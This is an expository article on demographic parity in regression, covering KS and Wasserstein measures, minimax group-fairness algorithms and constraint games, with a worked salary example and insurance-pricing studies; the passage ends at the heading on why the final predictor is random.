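# Minimax Methods for Demographic Parity in Regression and Their Cost in Accuracy

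## Fairness when the prediction is a number

A regression model predicts a number, such as the claims on a car insurance policy, a job candidate's market salary or a student's first-year grades. A classification model predicts a category, such as "approve" or "reject". Most research on algorithmic fairness began with classification, where demographic parity (or statistical parity) requires a model to approve people at the same rate in every demographic group. Applying this criterion to regression takes more care because numbers can differ between groups in more ways than yes-or-no decisions can. Many methods for doing so solve a minimax problem, which means they choose a predictor to make the worst case as mild as possible. Enforcing parity also tends to make predictions less accurate.

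Numerical predictions matter in practice because many institutions want a score rather than a recommended decision. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) observe in *Fair Regression* that practitioners often resist tools that recommend decisions because these limit their autonomy, while a score leaves the decision to them.

Insurance premiums are another such number. The insurance regulator of Washington, DC, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, collected data from every company selling private car insurance in the city. Insurers do not record race, so the examiners inferred it from names and addresses. According to the regulator's report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, which covers 2019 to 2021, white drivers paid $705 a year on average and Black drivers paid $1,031. Accounting for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors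 reduced the gap only from $326 to $271.

Where the examiners could match premiums with claims, insurers also paid out 2.38 times as much for the average Black driver as for the average white driver. They paid out 60 cents per dollar of premium for Black drivers and 36 cents for white drivers. An insurer who cared only about predicting claims would have no reason to close the premium gap. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry took the study as confirmation that pricing does not depend on race. DISB said that race is not itself a source of risk, and that factors it had no data on, such as credit-based insurance scores and homeownership discounts, might explain part of the gap. It added that wealthier drivers can more easily pay for some damage without filing a claim, which would make recorded claims an imperfect measure of risk.

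### The most accurate prediction and the noise it leaves

Write X for the features a model has about a person, S for the sensitive attribute (the variable, such as race or sex, that divides people into groups) and Y for the outcome. A predictor f turns X, and perhaps S, into a number. Squared loss charges it the square of its miss, (Y − f)², so a miss of 10 costs a hundred times as much as a miss of 1. The predictor with the smallest average squared loss is the regression function f*, the average outcome among people with the same features and group:

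f*(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

Real outcomes scatter around that average. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, write Y = f*(X, S) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero. Putting this into the squared loss and expanding the square gives, for any predictor f and any group s:

E[(Y − f)² | S = s] = σ_s² + E[(f* − f)² | S = s]

Here σ_s² is the variance of the noise in group s, and the left side is the group loss. The expansion also produces a cross term, 2ξ(f* − f), but it averages to zero because the noise averages zero among people with any given features and group, whatever f predicts for them. The noise variance on the right is the same for every predictor, so it does not affect which predictor is best, as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) points out. However, no predictor can bring a group's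 loss below its noise variance, which can differ between groups. If the available features are less informative about outcomes in one group, that group's loss will stay high even under the best possible predictor.

Some papers leave the noise out of the error. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020), for example, measures error as squared distance from f*, so f* itself has zero error. Below, group loss includes the noise unless stated otherwise.

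The running example is an invented population with two groups, where the outcome is a salary in thousands of dollars. Within each group, f* follows a normal distribution.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Mean of f* | 50 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of f* | 10 | 10 |
| Noise variance | 100 | 140 |
| Group loss when the predictor is f* | 100 | 140 |

The only loss under f* comes from noise. It averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 140 = 108 over the whole population, the lowest average any predictor can achieve. A predictor that gives everyone the population mean, 48, has an average squared distance from f* of 10² + 2² = 104 in group A and 10² + 8² = 164 in group B. This raises the losses to 204 in A and 304 in B, and the overall average to 224.

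### Equal distributions, not just equal averages

For a numerical prediction, demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. Equivalently, the prediction is statistically independent of S, so a person's predicted salary gives no information about their group. The definition does not involve the outcome Y. The lazy predictor, which predicts 48 for everyone, therefore satisfies parity, while f* violates it despite being as accurate as possible for both groups.

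Equal averages are a much weaker requirement. Suppose someone adjusts the predictions in the running example so that both groups have a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 10 in A and 5 in B. An employer who interviews everyone above 60 will interview 16% of group A and 2% of group B, even though the groups have the same average.

Regulators nonetheless tend to look at averages. DISB calls premiums racially equitable if the difference in average premium between groups is small enough after accounting for allowed factors. The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have life insurers regress premium rates on estimated race. A company would have to investigate further if it found a statistically significant difference and a group's rate was at least 5% above the average for all policies. A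 pricing model with equal averages but very unequal spreads across groups could pass such tests. Colorado had still not adopted testing rules when it reissued its waiver of the related reporting duty in June 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

Parity of the whole distribution closes this loophole. Agarwal and colleagues state it as a condition on every possible cutoff z:

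P(f ≥ z | S = s) = P(f ≥ z) for every group s and every z

Applying a single cutoff to everyone's scores later gives equal approval rates across groups, wherever the cutoff lies. This is valuable when the model's builders do not know the cutoff, or when it changes from year to year.

Full parity is also a demanding requirement. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) object that it can distort predictions in parts of the range where nobody has a fairness concern. They note that pay-transparency rules in the EU and the UK call for medians and quartiles, and they propose enforcing parity only at selected cutoffs or quantiles. Other researchers consider the whole distribution but allow a limited departure from parity, which they need a way to measure.

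### Two measures of the gap

Let F_s(t) be the share of group s whose prediction is at or below t. This is the group's cumulative distribution. The KS gap, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical distance between two groups' cumulative distributions:

KS = sup over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|

The supremum, "sup", is in effect the maximum. Chzhen and colleagues define demographic parity as a KS gap of zero between every pair of groups. Under f* in the running example, the two curves are farthest apart at t = 45, halfway between the means. There, 31% of A and 69% of B have predictions below 45, so the KS gap is about 0.38. A cutoff at 45 would admit 69% of A and 31% of B, and no other cutoff produces a larger difference.

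The quantile function describes the same distribution by giving the prediction at each rank. Q_s(u) is the prediction at rank u in group s, where ranks run from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so Q_s(0.5) is the median. In the running example, the median is 50 in A and 40 in B, the 90th percentile is 62.8 in A and 52.8 in B, and the difference is exactly 10 at every rank. Two groups have the same quantile function exactly when they have the same cumulative distribution, so parity at every rank is equivalent to parity at every cutoff.

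The Wasserstein-2 distance, W2, averages the differences between ranks:

W2² = ∫₀¹ (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))² du

In general, W2² is defined as the smallest average squared difference within pairs, over all ways of pairing the predictions in one group with those in the other. For numbers on a line, the best pairing matches the lowest with the lowest, and so on up to the highest with the highest. The smallest average is then the integral above, and W2 is the L2 distance between the quantile functions. Wang and colleagues describe it as the root-mean-square gap across ranks. In the running example, the gap is 10 at every rank, so W2² is 100 and W2 is 10.

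Both measures are zero exactly when parity holds, but they can differ sharply on the size of a violation. The KS gap compares shares of people and ignores how far apart their predictions are. If the group means were 60 apart instead of 10, the KS gap would be 0.997. Doubling the separation to 120 would barely raise it, but W2 would go from 60 to 120. If instead the groups started at perfect parity and the predictions of the top 1% of group B rose by 1,000, the KS gap would be only 0.01, because few people are affected, but W2 would be 100. Chzhen and Schreuder proved, however, that if the predictions have bounded densities, a small value of their W2-based measure of unfairness forces the KS gaps to be small as well, though the guarantee weakens as the densities become more peaked.

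The main argument for W2 is that, like squared loss, it averages squared differences. This is also why some methods give every group the same compromise distribution, called the barycentre. The KS gap is better for anyone who cares about approval rates, because it bounds the disparity in those rates at any cutoff, whatever the units of the score.

### Whether the predictor may use the group

As defined above, f* takes the group as an input. Such predictors are called attribute-aware, and they can adjust each group's predictions separately. An attribute-unaware predictor uses only X. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, say the unaware setting matters because the law may prohibit direct use of the sensitive attribute, or the attribute may be missing at prediction time. The running example assumes an attribute-aware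 predictor.

Leaving the attribute out does not bring about parity, because other features, such as an address, carry information about it. *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026) compared quotes for American home insurance, holding more than 150 characteristics of the owner, the house and the policy fixed so that only the location varied. Premiums were 16% higher in predominantly Black ZIP codes than in predominantly white ones, and 30% higher in predominantly Hispanic ones. Controls for state, environmental risk, housing and past claims reduced these differences to 10% and 11%, respectively. The study compares neighbourhoods, not individuals, and its publisher, the Consumer Federation of America, acknowledges that the method does not establish a causal link between racial composition and premiums.

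Parity can be enforced without using the attribute. For two groups, Divol and Gaucher proved that the most accurate unaware predictor satisfying parity depends on the average outcome given the features and on a score built from the probabilities that a person with those features belongs to each group. In effect, it estimates the person's group and then corrects for it. A feature unrelated to the outcome can therefore change someone's prediction because it is informative about race or sex. This predictor can also reverse the order of two people in the same group, giving the lower prediction to the one with the higher expected outcome. The most accurate attribute-aware predictor satisfying parity never does this.

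### Three problems called "minimax"

In a minimax problem, one player minimises a quantity and an opponent maximises it. Papers on fair regression use "minimax" for three problems that differ in who the opponent is.

In minimax group fairness, the opponent picks a group. The predictor's task is to make the worst-group loss, the largest of the group losses, as small as possible:

minimise over f the maximum over s of E[(Y − f)² | S = s]

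In the running example, this opponent responds to f* by picking group B, whose loss is 140. Agarwal and colleagues study the related approach of bounded group loss, which minimises the overall loss while keeping every group's loss below a set limit. Both approaches concern the accuracy of predictions within each group, and neither compares the groups' distributions of predictions.

A different opponent enforces parity itself. Here the designer starts with a constrained problem, such as minimising the loss while keeping each group's cumulative distribution within a tolerance of the whole population's, and hands the constraints to a second player who sets a price λ on each violation:

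minimise over f the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of: loss(f) + Σ λ × (violation − tolerance)

If the predictor violates a constraint, the constraint player can raise the penalty for that violation without limit, so the predictor does best by satisfying the constraints. In the running example, a constraint player facing f* would put a large penalty on differences at cutoffs near 45, where the groups differ most. Adversarial training replaces the list of penalties with a second model that predicts a person's group from the predictor's output, and it trains the predictor to make that second model fail.

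Statisticians use "minimax" for something else again. Their minimising player chooses an estimator, meaning a procedure that turns n training examples into a predictor, and the opponent chooses the data distribution from some specified class:

minimise over fair estimators the maximum over distributions of the expected error

The resulting value, the minimax rate, is the error that even the best fair procedure must risk with n examples. The maximum is taken over possible populations, of which the running example is one, and training involves no second player. Chzhen and Schreuder analyse a linear model in which each group's outcomes carry a fixed offset, and *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (2022) also derives the minimax error for a linear model. Neither result is about the worst-off group, since the error that Chzhen and Schreuder bound is a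 weighted average over all groups.

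## Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Algorithms for minimax group fairness usually let the opponent choose a weight w_s for each group instead of picking one group outright. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. With L_s(f) as the loss of group s under predictor f, the problem becomes:

minimise over f the maximum over w of Σ_s w_s L_s(f)

The answer stays the same because a weighted average of the losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and the opponent attains the largest loss by putting all the weight on the group with that loss. The advantage of using weights is that, for any fixed weights, minimising this average is an ordinary regression in which some people count more than others. Standard software can solve that regression, but the right weights still have to be found.

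Without restrictions on the predictor, the running example is too easy to show this at work: f* has the smallest possible loss in both groups, so it is the best reply to any weights. Suppose instead that the designer must predict the same number, c, for everyone. The losses are then

L_A = 200 + (c − 50)² and L_B = 240 + (c − 40)²

where 200 is group A's noise variance plus the variance of f* within the group, and 240 is the same sum for group B. The overall loss is smallest at c = 48, with losses of 204 and 304. Lowering c helps B and hurts A until the two losses meet at c = 43, where both are 249. This is the minimax prediction. At the saddle point the weights are 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, because 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 43. The price is a rise in the overall loss from 224 to 249.

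Making the worst outcome as good as possible is an old idea in scheduling and fair division. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, applied it to the losses of demographic groups in classification. They also required "no unnecessary harm", their term for Pareto efficiency, which means that no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one.

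Martinez and colleagues got their most striking result when predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. The ordinary model classified only 19% of the worst-off group correctly. Minimax training raised this to 73% but lowered accuracy over all patients from 90% to 76%. However, the eight groups were based on age, ethnicity and whether the patient had died. Deaths were rare, and the ordinary model missed most of them. When they predicted incomes from census data with groups based only on gender and ethnicity, worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with ordinary training and at most 81.0% with minimax training.

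### Reweighting the groups round by round

Martinez and colleagues searched for the weights with an algorithm that usually converged in practice, but they had no general proof that it would. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Convergent Algorithms for (Relaxed) Minimax Fairness*, supplied an algorithm with a proof, MinimaxFair, and extended the approach to regression. They call the two players the learner and the regulator. The game runs as follows:

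1. The regulator starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the population, so the learner's first model is the ordinary regression.
2. The learner fits the model that minimises the weighted sum of group losses. In linear regression this is weighted least squares, where each of the n_s people in group s counts with weight w_s / n_s.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size. Groups with larger losses gain weight relative to the others.
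4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The final predictor is an equal mixture of all T models, which means that it picks one of them at random to make a prediction.

The table shows the first rounds for the running example when the learner must predict a single number. The step size is 0.01, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Round | Weight on B | Prediction | Loss in A | Loss in B |
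|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 48.0 | 204 | 304 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 46.0 | 216 | 275 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 44.5 | 230 | 260 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 43.8 | 239 | 254 |
| Limit | 0.70 | 43.0 | 249 | 249 |

The individual models converge here, but they don't always. The regulator can overshoot, making successive models alternate in which group they favour, so the guarantee covers the mixture of models and not the last one.

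Choosing a model at random would be awkward for salaries, since two identical people could receive different predictions. Averaging the T models' predictions avoids this. Because squared loss is convex, the averaged prediction gives every group a loss no larger than its expected loss under the mixture. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the coefficients.

Fitting a full regression in every round can be slow on large datasets. In each round, Awasthi, Kleindessner and colleagues (2020) instead find the group that is worst off under the current model, draw a data point from it and update the model on that point. They proved a rate of convergence for convex problems, including linear regression.

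### Setting a limit on every group's loss

An exact minimax solution may sacrifice a lot of overall accuracy for a small gain in the worst group. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair lets the designer choose a limit γ:

minimise the overall loss, subject to L_s(f) ≤ γ for every group s

The regulator now sets a price λ_s on each group's excess over the limit. With p_s as the group's share of the population, the players contest the quantity

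Σ_s [(p_s + λ_s) L_s(f) − λ_s γ]

All multipliers λ_s start at zero. In each round, the learner minimises the loss with weight p_s + λ_s on each group s, where p_s is the group's share of the population. The regulator then changes each multiplier by η × (L_s − γ), where η is the step size, L_s is the group's loss and γ is the limit on that loss, setting the multiplier to zero if it would turn negative. A group's weight therefore rises while its loss is above the limit, and eventually returns to p_s if its loss stays safely below it.

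In the running example, with a single prediction c for everyone, no limit below 249 is achievable. A limit of 260 allows c = 44.5, with losses of 231 in A and 260 in B. The overall loss is then 236, so raising the worst group's loss by 11 recovers half of the accuracy that the exact minimax solution gave up. The Lagrange multiplier on B's limit converges to 0.79, which means that loosening the limit by 1 from this point lowers the overall loss by about 0.79.

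This constrained problem is the bounded group loss of Agarwal and colleagues, who also allow a separate limit for each group. Minimax group fairness corresponds to the tightest common limit that any predictor can meet. Loosening that limit can improve overall accuracy but raise the worst-off group's loss. Agarwal and colleagues had in mind services such as speech and face recognition, where every group should get acceptable quality. They also recommend using the limit as a diagnostic. If no predictor can meet it for some group, the remedy is to collect more data on that group or find more informative features. In the running example, no model could meet a limit of 130 for group B, because the group's noise variance is 140.

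*M²FGB* (2025) also compromises, by minimising a mixture of the overall loss and the worst-group loss. It trains by gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding models one after another. Minimising the worst-group loss alone does nothing to improve the other groups once the worst-off group has reached the lowest loss its data permit. Including the overall loss fixes this and makes the model less dependent on a small group's few examples.

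### How many rounds and how many people

Both of the algorithms that Diana and colleagues propose come with a guaranteed number of rounds. After rescaling so that losses lie between 0 and 1, MinimaxFair with K groups comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-group loss after

T = ln K / (2ε²)

rounds. For 4 groups and a tolerance of 0.05, this is 1.386 / 0.005, or 278 rounds. The relaxed version needs

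T = (1 / 4ε²) × (1/ε² + 2K)²

rounds to bring both the overall loss and every group's limit within ε of their targets. The same 4 groups and tolerance give 100 × 408², or about 16.6 million rounds.

The gap arises because the regulator in MinimaxFair only divides a fixed total weight among the groups. In the relaxed game, penalty weights must be able to rise as high as 1/ε, so that the penalty for exceeding a limit by more than ε is greater than the largest possible loss, and the proof has to allow for this much larger range of moves. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by roughly 64.

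A tolerance of 0.05 can also be larger than the loss itself, as in one experiment by Diana and colleagues where the final worst-group loss was below 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.001, the bounds become about 690,000 rounds and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ rounds. The second bound is a poor guide to actual running times, since Diana and colleagues ran the relaxed algorithm on real data for a series of limits.

More rounds cannot make up for a shortage of people. A group's loss on the training data differs from its loss in the population, and for a group of n_s people the bound on the difference is of order

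√[(log(1/δ) + d log n_s) / n_s]

where d measures how complex the models are and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. A guarantee about the worst group has to hold for every group at once, so the smallest group determines how strong it is. When the complexity term dominates, the bound for a group of 100 is about seven times as wide as for a group of 10,000. Adding more members of the large group does nothing to narrow it.

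Giving a small group more weight does not make up for a lack of data on it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies linear regression with two groups and uses separate parameters for the importance a planner attaches to a group's errors and the group's share of the sample. A planner can therefore oversample a group to learn more about it without giving it more priority in the final predictor.

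### Crime rates and rented bicycles

Linear regression suits MinimaxFair because software can solve each round exactly. Diana and colleagues tried it on a dataset of 1,594 American communities, with 133 features from the 1990 census and from police and crime statistics. They predicted violent crime rates and grouped the communities by the most common race among residents.

Diana and colleagues report that ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 0.005 in plurality-white communities and 0.3 in plurality-Black communities, the group with the largest error. The 0.3 is probably a misprint for 0.03. Crime rates in this dataset run from 0 to 1, so predicting 0.5 everywhere would keep every group's error at or below 0.25, and a regression with 133 features should do far better. The algorithm moved weight from the white communities to the Black ones, and the worst-group error fell to slightly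 under 0.02. If the initial error was 0.03, this is a reduction of about a third, rather than the fifteenfold reduction that 0.3 would imply.

Three of the groups finished with nearly equal errors, plurality-white communities finished slightly below them, and the overall error rose during training. Near-ties for the highest error are common in minimax solutions. When the worst-off group can improve only at another group's expense, training reduces its error until a second group's error is equally high. All these errors were measured on the communities used for training. With so many features and so few communities, errors on other communities could be noticeably larger.

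The evidence on new data comes from Seoul's bicycle-sharing system, where the task was to predict the number of bikes rented in each of 8,760 hours and the groups were the four seasons. Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of the data and found almost identical errors on the training and withheld hours in every season. The bound would lead us to expect this with around 2,000 hours per season, but the result does not show how the method behaves with a group of 50.

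### Should every group have the same loss?

Many definitions of fairness ask for equal errors across groups, often in the hope that the worst-off group's error will fall. Diana and colleagues compared equal errors with minimax on the bicycle data. Requiring equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to that of the worst season, and no season improved.

A predictor that gives every group the same loss cannot give any group a lower loss than the minimax predictor does. If the equal loss is g, the minimax predictor's worst-group loss is at most g, because it is the lowest achievable, and so every group's loss is at most g. In the running example, f* has a loss of 100 for group A and 140 for group B. No predictor can lower B's loss, so equalising the losses means making A's predictions worse, for instance by lowering all of them by 6.3, the square root of 40. This raises A's loss to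 140 and the overall loss from 108 to 140, while B's loss stays the same.

Training for equal errors can also raise the error of the worst-off group. Diana and colleagues predicted whether people would reoffend using COMPAS, a dataset of arrests from a Florida county, with groups for both race and sex. Minimax training produced group error rates from 0.295 to about 0.325, while training for equal errors produced rates of 0.38 to 0.39 in every group. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best model for a classification task like this one, so part of the difference may come from poor optimisation.

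Equal errors are also harder to compute in regression. A sum of squared errors with non-negative weights is convex, so weighted least squares can find its minimum. Under an equality constraint, however, the constraint player must also be able to reward the learner for raising a group's error when it is too low, and a large enough reward gives that group a negative weight. In the single-prediction example, a weight of 1 on B and −2 on A makes the objective (c − 40)² − 2(c − 50)² plus a constant. This falls without limit as c grows, so no finite salary minimises it. Diana and colleagues could run the equal-error method on the bicycle data only because its weights happened to stay non-negative. MinimaxFair and its relaxed version always use non-negative weights.

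A defender of equal errors can accept this and still object that it takes the data and features as given. Group B's loss of 140 is the minimum only for the features the designer chose to collect. If an institution may deploy f*, it may lose too little money from B's poorer predictions to justify collecting better data. If it must equalise errors, its predictions get worse for group A, usually the larger and more profitable group, so it has a reason to collect data that improve predictions for B. Equality may also matter in its own right when people compete for the same jobs or loans and one group's applications are judged less accurately.

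Requiring equal losses does give an institution an incentive to improve its predictions for the worse-off group, but a limit on every group's loss can provide the same incentive. If a regulator set the limit at 120, the institution could not deploy any model until it had found features that predicted B's salaries better, and it would never have to make A's predictions worse. No theorem about losses can settle whether equality is valuable in itself. Martinez and colleagues leave that question to policymakers and note that anyone who wants equal losses can start from the minimax model and raise the losses of the better-off groups. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. If the records understate what one group earns or claims, minimax and equal-error methods both compare the wrong losses.

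### Several groups and several kinds of loss

With three or more groups, many predictors can share the smallest worst-group loss and still treat the remaining groups very differently. The relaxed algorithm picks the one with the lowest overall loss. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) instead extend the minimax principle to the remaining groups. They minimise the second-highest group error among all minimax models, then the third-highest among those that remain, and so on.

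Overestimating the minimax error at the first step, even by an arbitrarily small amount, can change the outcome a great deal. In their example, one model has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in three groups, and another has errors of 0.5 + ε, 0 and 0.5, where ε is small and positive. Only the first model is exactly minimax, so the exact solution has a third-highest error of 0. If the designer overestimates the minimax error by ε/2, an equal mixture of the two models becomes acceptable. Its errors are about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which lowers the second-highest error but raises the third-highest from 0 to 0.25. They therefore propose a more tolerant definition of an approximate solution, which linear regression can satisfy efficiently.

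Another difficulty is that raw losses include noise, which no prediction can remove. Suppose group B's noise variance were 400 instead of 140 and the designer again had to make a single prediction. The noise would give B the larger loss at every sensible prediction, so the minimax choice would be 40, the best value for B, however much that increased A's loss.

One response is to compare each group's loss with its lowest possible loss. Minimising the largest difference, known as minimax regret, gives a prediction of 45 in the example, whatever the noise. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) argues that regret is still in absolute units, so a group whose outcomes vary more can dominate. It instead measures how far each group has moved from a baseline towards its own lowest possible loss, and maximises the smallest of these relative improvements.

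An older alternative maximises the smallest amount of variance explained in any group, E[Y² | S = s] − L_s(f). The noise variance appears in both terms and cancels. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, studied linear models of this kind and found that their estimated coefficients may not be even approximately normally distributed, so the usual confidence intervals can miss the true value too often. Guo developed a sampling method that corrects these intervals.

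These criteria matter only when improving the predictor's accuracy for one group reduces it for another. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) proved in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that ordinary training already achieves the smallest worst-group loss on the training data if the features reveal each person's group and the class of models is flexible enough to combine a separate predictor for each group. If the ordinary model were not the best possible for some group, using that group's best predictor for its members would lower the overall loss, which contradicts the assumption that training had minimised it.

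Singh and colleagues tested this on 36 classification datasets with five types of model, giving each model the group as a feature. For every type, worst-group accuracy on new data was on average less than one percentage point lower after ordinary training than after minimax training. With log loss, which also reflects how confident the predictions are, they could not establish this for logistic regression or decision trees. For regression, the support comes from the theorem, which does not depend on the kind of loss.

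*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) begins by fitting a separate model to each group. This step also relies on the fact that f* minimises the squared loss within every group. Minimax training can therefore help most when the model is simple or cannot identify the group. The linear model of crime rates, for example, had the group as an input but had to use the same slopes for every group.

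### A small worst-group loss does not bring parity

In the running example, f* solves the minimax problem but has a KS gap of 0.38, so a minimax solution can be far from parity. Minimax solutions can also have different gaps, because any predictor that agrees with f* in group B and keeps group A's loss at or below 140 has the same worst-group loss as f*.

| Predictor | Loss in A | Loss in B | KS gap |
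|---|---|---|---|
| f* | 100 | 140 | 0.38 |
| f*, lowered by 6.3 in group A | 140 | 140 | 0.15 |
| f*, raised by 6.3 in group A | 140 | 140 | 0.59 |
| 50 for group A, 40 for group B | 200 | 240 | 1 |
| 48 for everyone | 204 | 304 | 0 |

The first three predictors are equally good by the minimax criterion, although their KS gaps range from 0.15 to 0.59. The second and third each have the same loss in both groups, so equal losses do not ensure parity either. Martinez and colleagues' condition of no unnecessary harm would select f* from the three, even though f* does not have the smallest gap.

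The last row shows the reverse, with perfect parity but large losses. Predicting 50 for A and 40 for B gives lower losses in both groups but the largest possible KS gap, because every member of A gets a higher prediction than every member of B.

Neither criterion therefore implies the other. If everyone in group A earned 50 more and f* rose to match, the group losses would remain 100 and 140, but the KS gap would rise to 0.997. Reweighting the group losses cannot reveal that change, so a designer who wants parity must add it to the problem, for example by constraining the two groups' distributions of predictions.

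## Demographic parity as a game between a predictor and a constraint player

To turn parity into a constrained problem, Agarwal and colleagues allow each group's share of predictions at or above a cutoff z to differ from the whole population's share by at most a tolerance ε_s:

minimise loss(f), subject to |g_s(z)| ≤ ε_s for every group s and every cutoff z

where g_s(z) = P(f ≥ z | S = s) − P(f ≥ z)

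A tolerance of zero requires exact parity, and a larger one gives up some parity for accuracy. Because each group is compared with the whole population, the same tolerance is stricter for a small group. In the running example, group A makes up 80% of the population, so the overall distribution looks much like A's. Under f*, the KS gap between the two groups is 0.38, while the gap from the overall distribution is 0.08 for A and 0.31 for B. A common tolerance of 0.1 would therefore restrict only B's gap, and it would limit the KS gap between the groups to 0.125.

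### A price for every cutoff

A group's share can be too high or too low, so the constraint player sets two prices for each group and cutoff, λ⁺ and λ⁻. The players contest the Lagrangian:

L(f, λ) = loss(f) + Σ over s and z of [λ⁺_{s,z} (g_s(z) − ε_s) + λ⁻_{s,z} (−g_s(z) − ε_s)]

The predictor minimises this quantity and the constraint player maximises it by choosing nonnegative multipliers that sum to at most C. Since L is linear in the multipliers, the constraint player's best reply is to put all of C on the group and cutoff that exceed their tolerance by the most. If nothing exceeds its tolerance, it sets every multiplier to zero. Against f*, the constraint player would put all of C on group B's low share at the cutoff of 45.

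Suppose that price is 1, with the loss in the units of the running example. Per person, this amounts to a charge of 1 for each member of A with a prediction at or above 45, and a reward of 4 for each such member of B. The reward is larger because B is a quarter of A's size, so each of its members changes the group's share by more. The predictor then does best to make two changes to f*:

- It lowers members of A to just below 45 if their f* is less than 1 above the cutoff, because the squared error this adds is smaller than the charge.
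- It raises members of B to 45 if their f* is less than 2 below the cutoff, because the squared error is smaller than the reward.

The gap between the two groups' shares at 45 falls from 0.38 to 0.27, but the gap at 46 is still 0.38. The constraint player's best reply is then to move the penalty to 46, and the two players could keep responding to each other along the salary scale without settling. The algorithm avoids this by changing penalties gradually and averaging over rounds.

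### Turning a regression into yes-or-no questions

An algorithm cannot keep a separate Lagrange multiplier for each of infinitely many cutoffs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rescale outcomes and predictions to lie between 0 and 1, and round each prediction down to a multiple of 1/N. The share of rounded predictions at or above any cutoff equals the share at or above the lowest level that reaches that cutoff, so only N cutoffs matter. With two groups and 40 levels, the constraint player sets 160 multipliers, because each pair of group and level needs one for each direction of disparity.

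Rounding changes the loss by at most 1/N, provided the loss never changes by more than the prediction does. Half the squared error meets this condition on the 0-to-1 scale. But the bound is very loose. If salaries run from 0 to 100, 40 levels mean steps of 2.5, and the squared loss could rise by 500 under the bound, even though the loss of f* is only 108. Predicting the middle of each step would add about 0.5.

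A prediction on this grid is equivalent to a yes-or-no answer at each level z to the question "is the prediction at least z?" A prediction of 0.5 means yes at every level up to 0.5 and no above it. Each yes has a cost, which reflects the change in loss from moving the prediction up past that level. For half the squared error, the cost is exactly z − y. If someone's outcome y was 0.52, a yes at 0.4 has a cost of −0.12 and a yes at 0.6 a cost of 0.08. The sum of these costs divided by N equals the loss, up to a constant.

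The constraint player's prices enter the same sum. For a member of group s, they change the cost of a yes at level z by

N × (λ_{s,z} / p_s − Σ_a λ_{a,z})

where p_s is the group's share of the population, λ_{s,z} is λ⁺ minus λ⁻, and the sum runs over all groups a. The charge of 1 and the reward of 4 in the example come from this formula, after division by N. The learner's task has become cost-sensitive classification, which means choosing yes or no when mistakes have different costs. Many standard classifiers can handle such a task after some adaptation.

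The classification dataset needs one row for each person and level, so 1,000 people and 40 levels make 40,000 rows. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a shortcut, which fits an ordinary least-squares regression to computed targets instead of the outcomes. Each person's target is the prediction with the lowest total loss, given that person's outcome and group. On 1,000 law students, fitting a linear model took 3.5 seconds this way and 18.9 seconds by classification. The shortcut isn't guaranteed to find the best reply, because the total loss jumps at a cutoff with a penalty on it, while the squared distance from a target changes smoothly.

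### The rounds of the game

1. All prices start equal.
2. The learner finds the predictor with the lowest loss plus charges.
3. The constraint player adds η × (violation − tolerance) to a running score θ for each price, where η is a step size. The new price is C × exp(θ) / (1 + the sum of exp(θ) over all prices). Prices rise where violations persist. The 1 in the denominator allows all of them to shrink towards zero if the predictor stays within every tolerance.
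4. The algorithm averages the predictors and the prices from all rounds so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than ν by switching to a best reply against the other's average. Otherwise, it returns to step 2.

The result, as in MinimaxFair, is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for K groups, the algorithm stops within

16C² ln(2KN + 1) / ν²

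rounds. On the training data, the mixture's loss is then at most 2ν above the lowest that the constraints allow on the grid, and no gap exceeds its tolerance by more than (2 + 2ν)/C. A higher cap therefore gives tighter parity but may take more rounds. With two groups, 40 levels, C = 100 and ν = 0.01, the gaps exceed their tolerances by at most 0.02, but the bound on the number of rounds is about 8 billion. At 3.5 seconds per fit, that would take centuries. The bound proves that the algorithm stops, and the check in step 4 allows it to stop far sooner.

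These guarantees extend to new people with some extra error. Under typical assumptions and ignoring logarithms, the extra loss shrinks like 1/√n for n people, and the extra gap for a group of n_s people shrinks like 1/√n_s. As with group losses, the guarantee is weakest for the smallest group. A common tolerance is also strictest for that group.

### Why the final predictor is random

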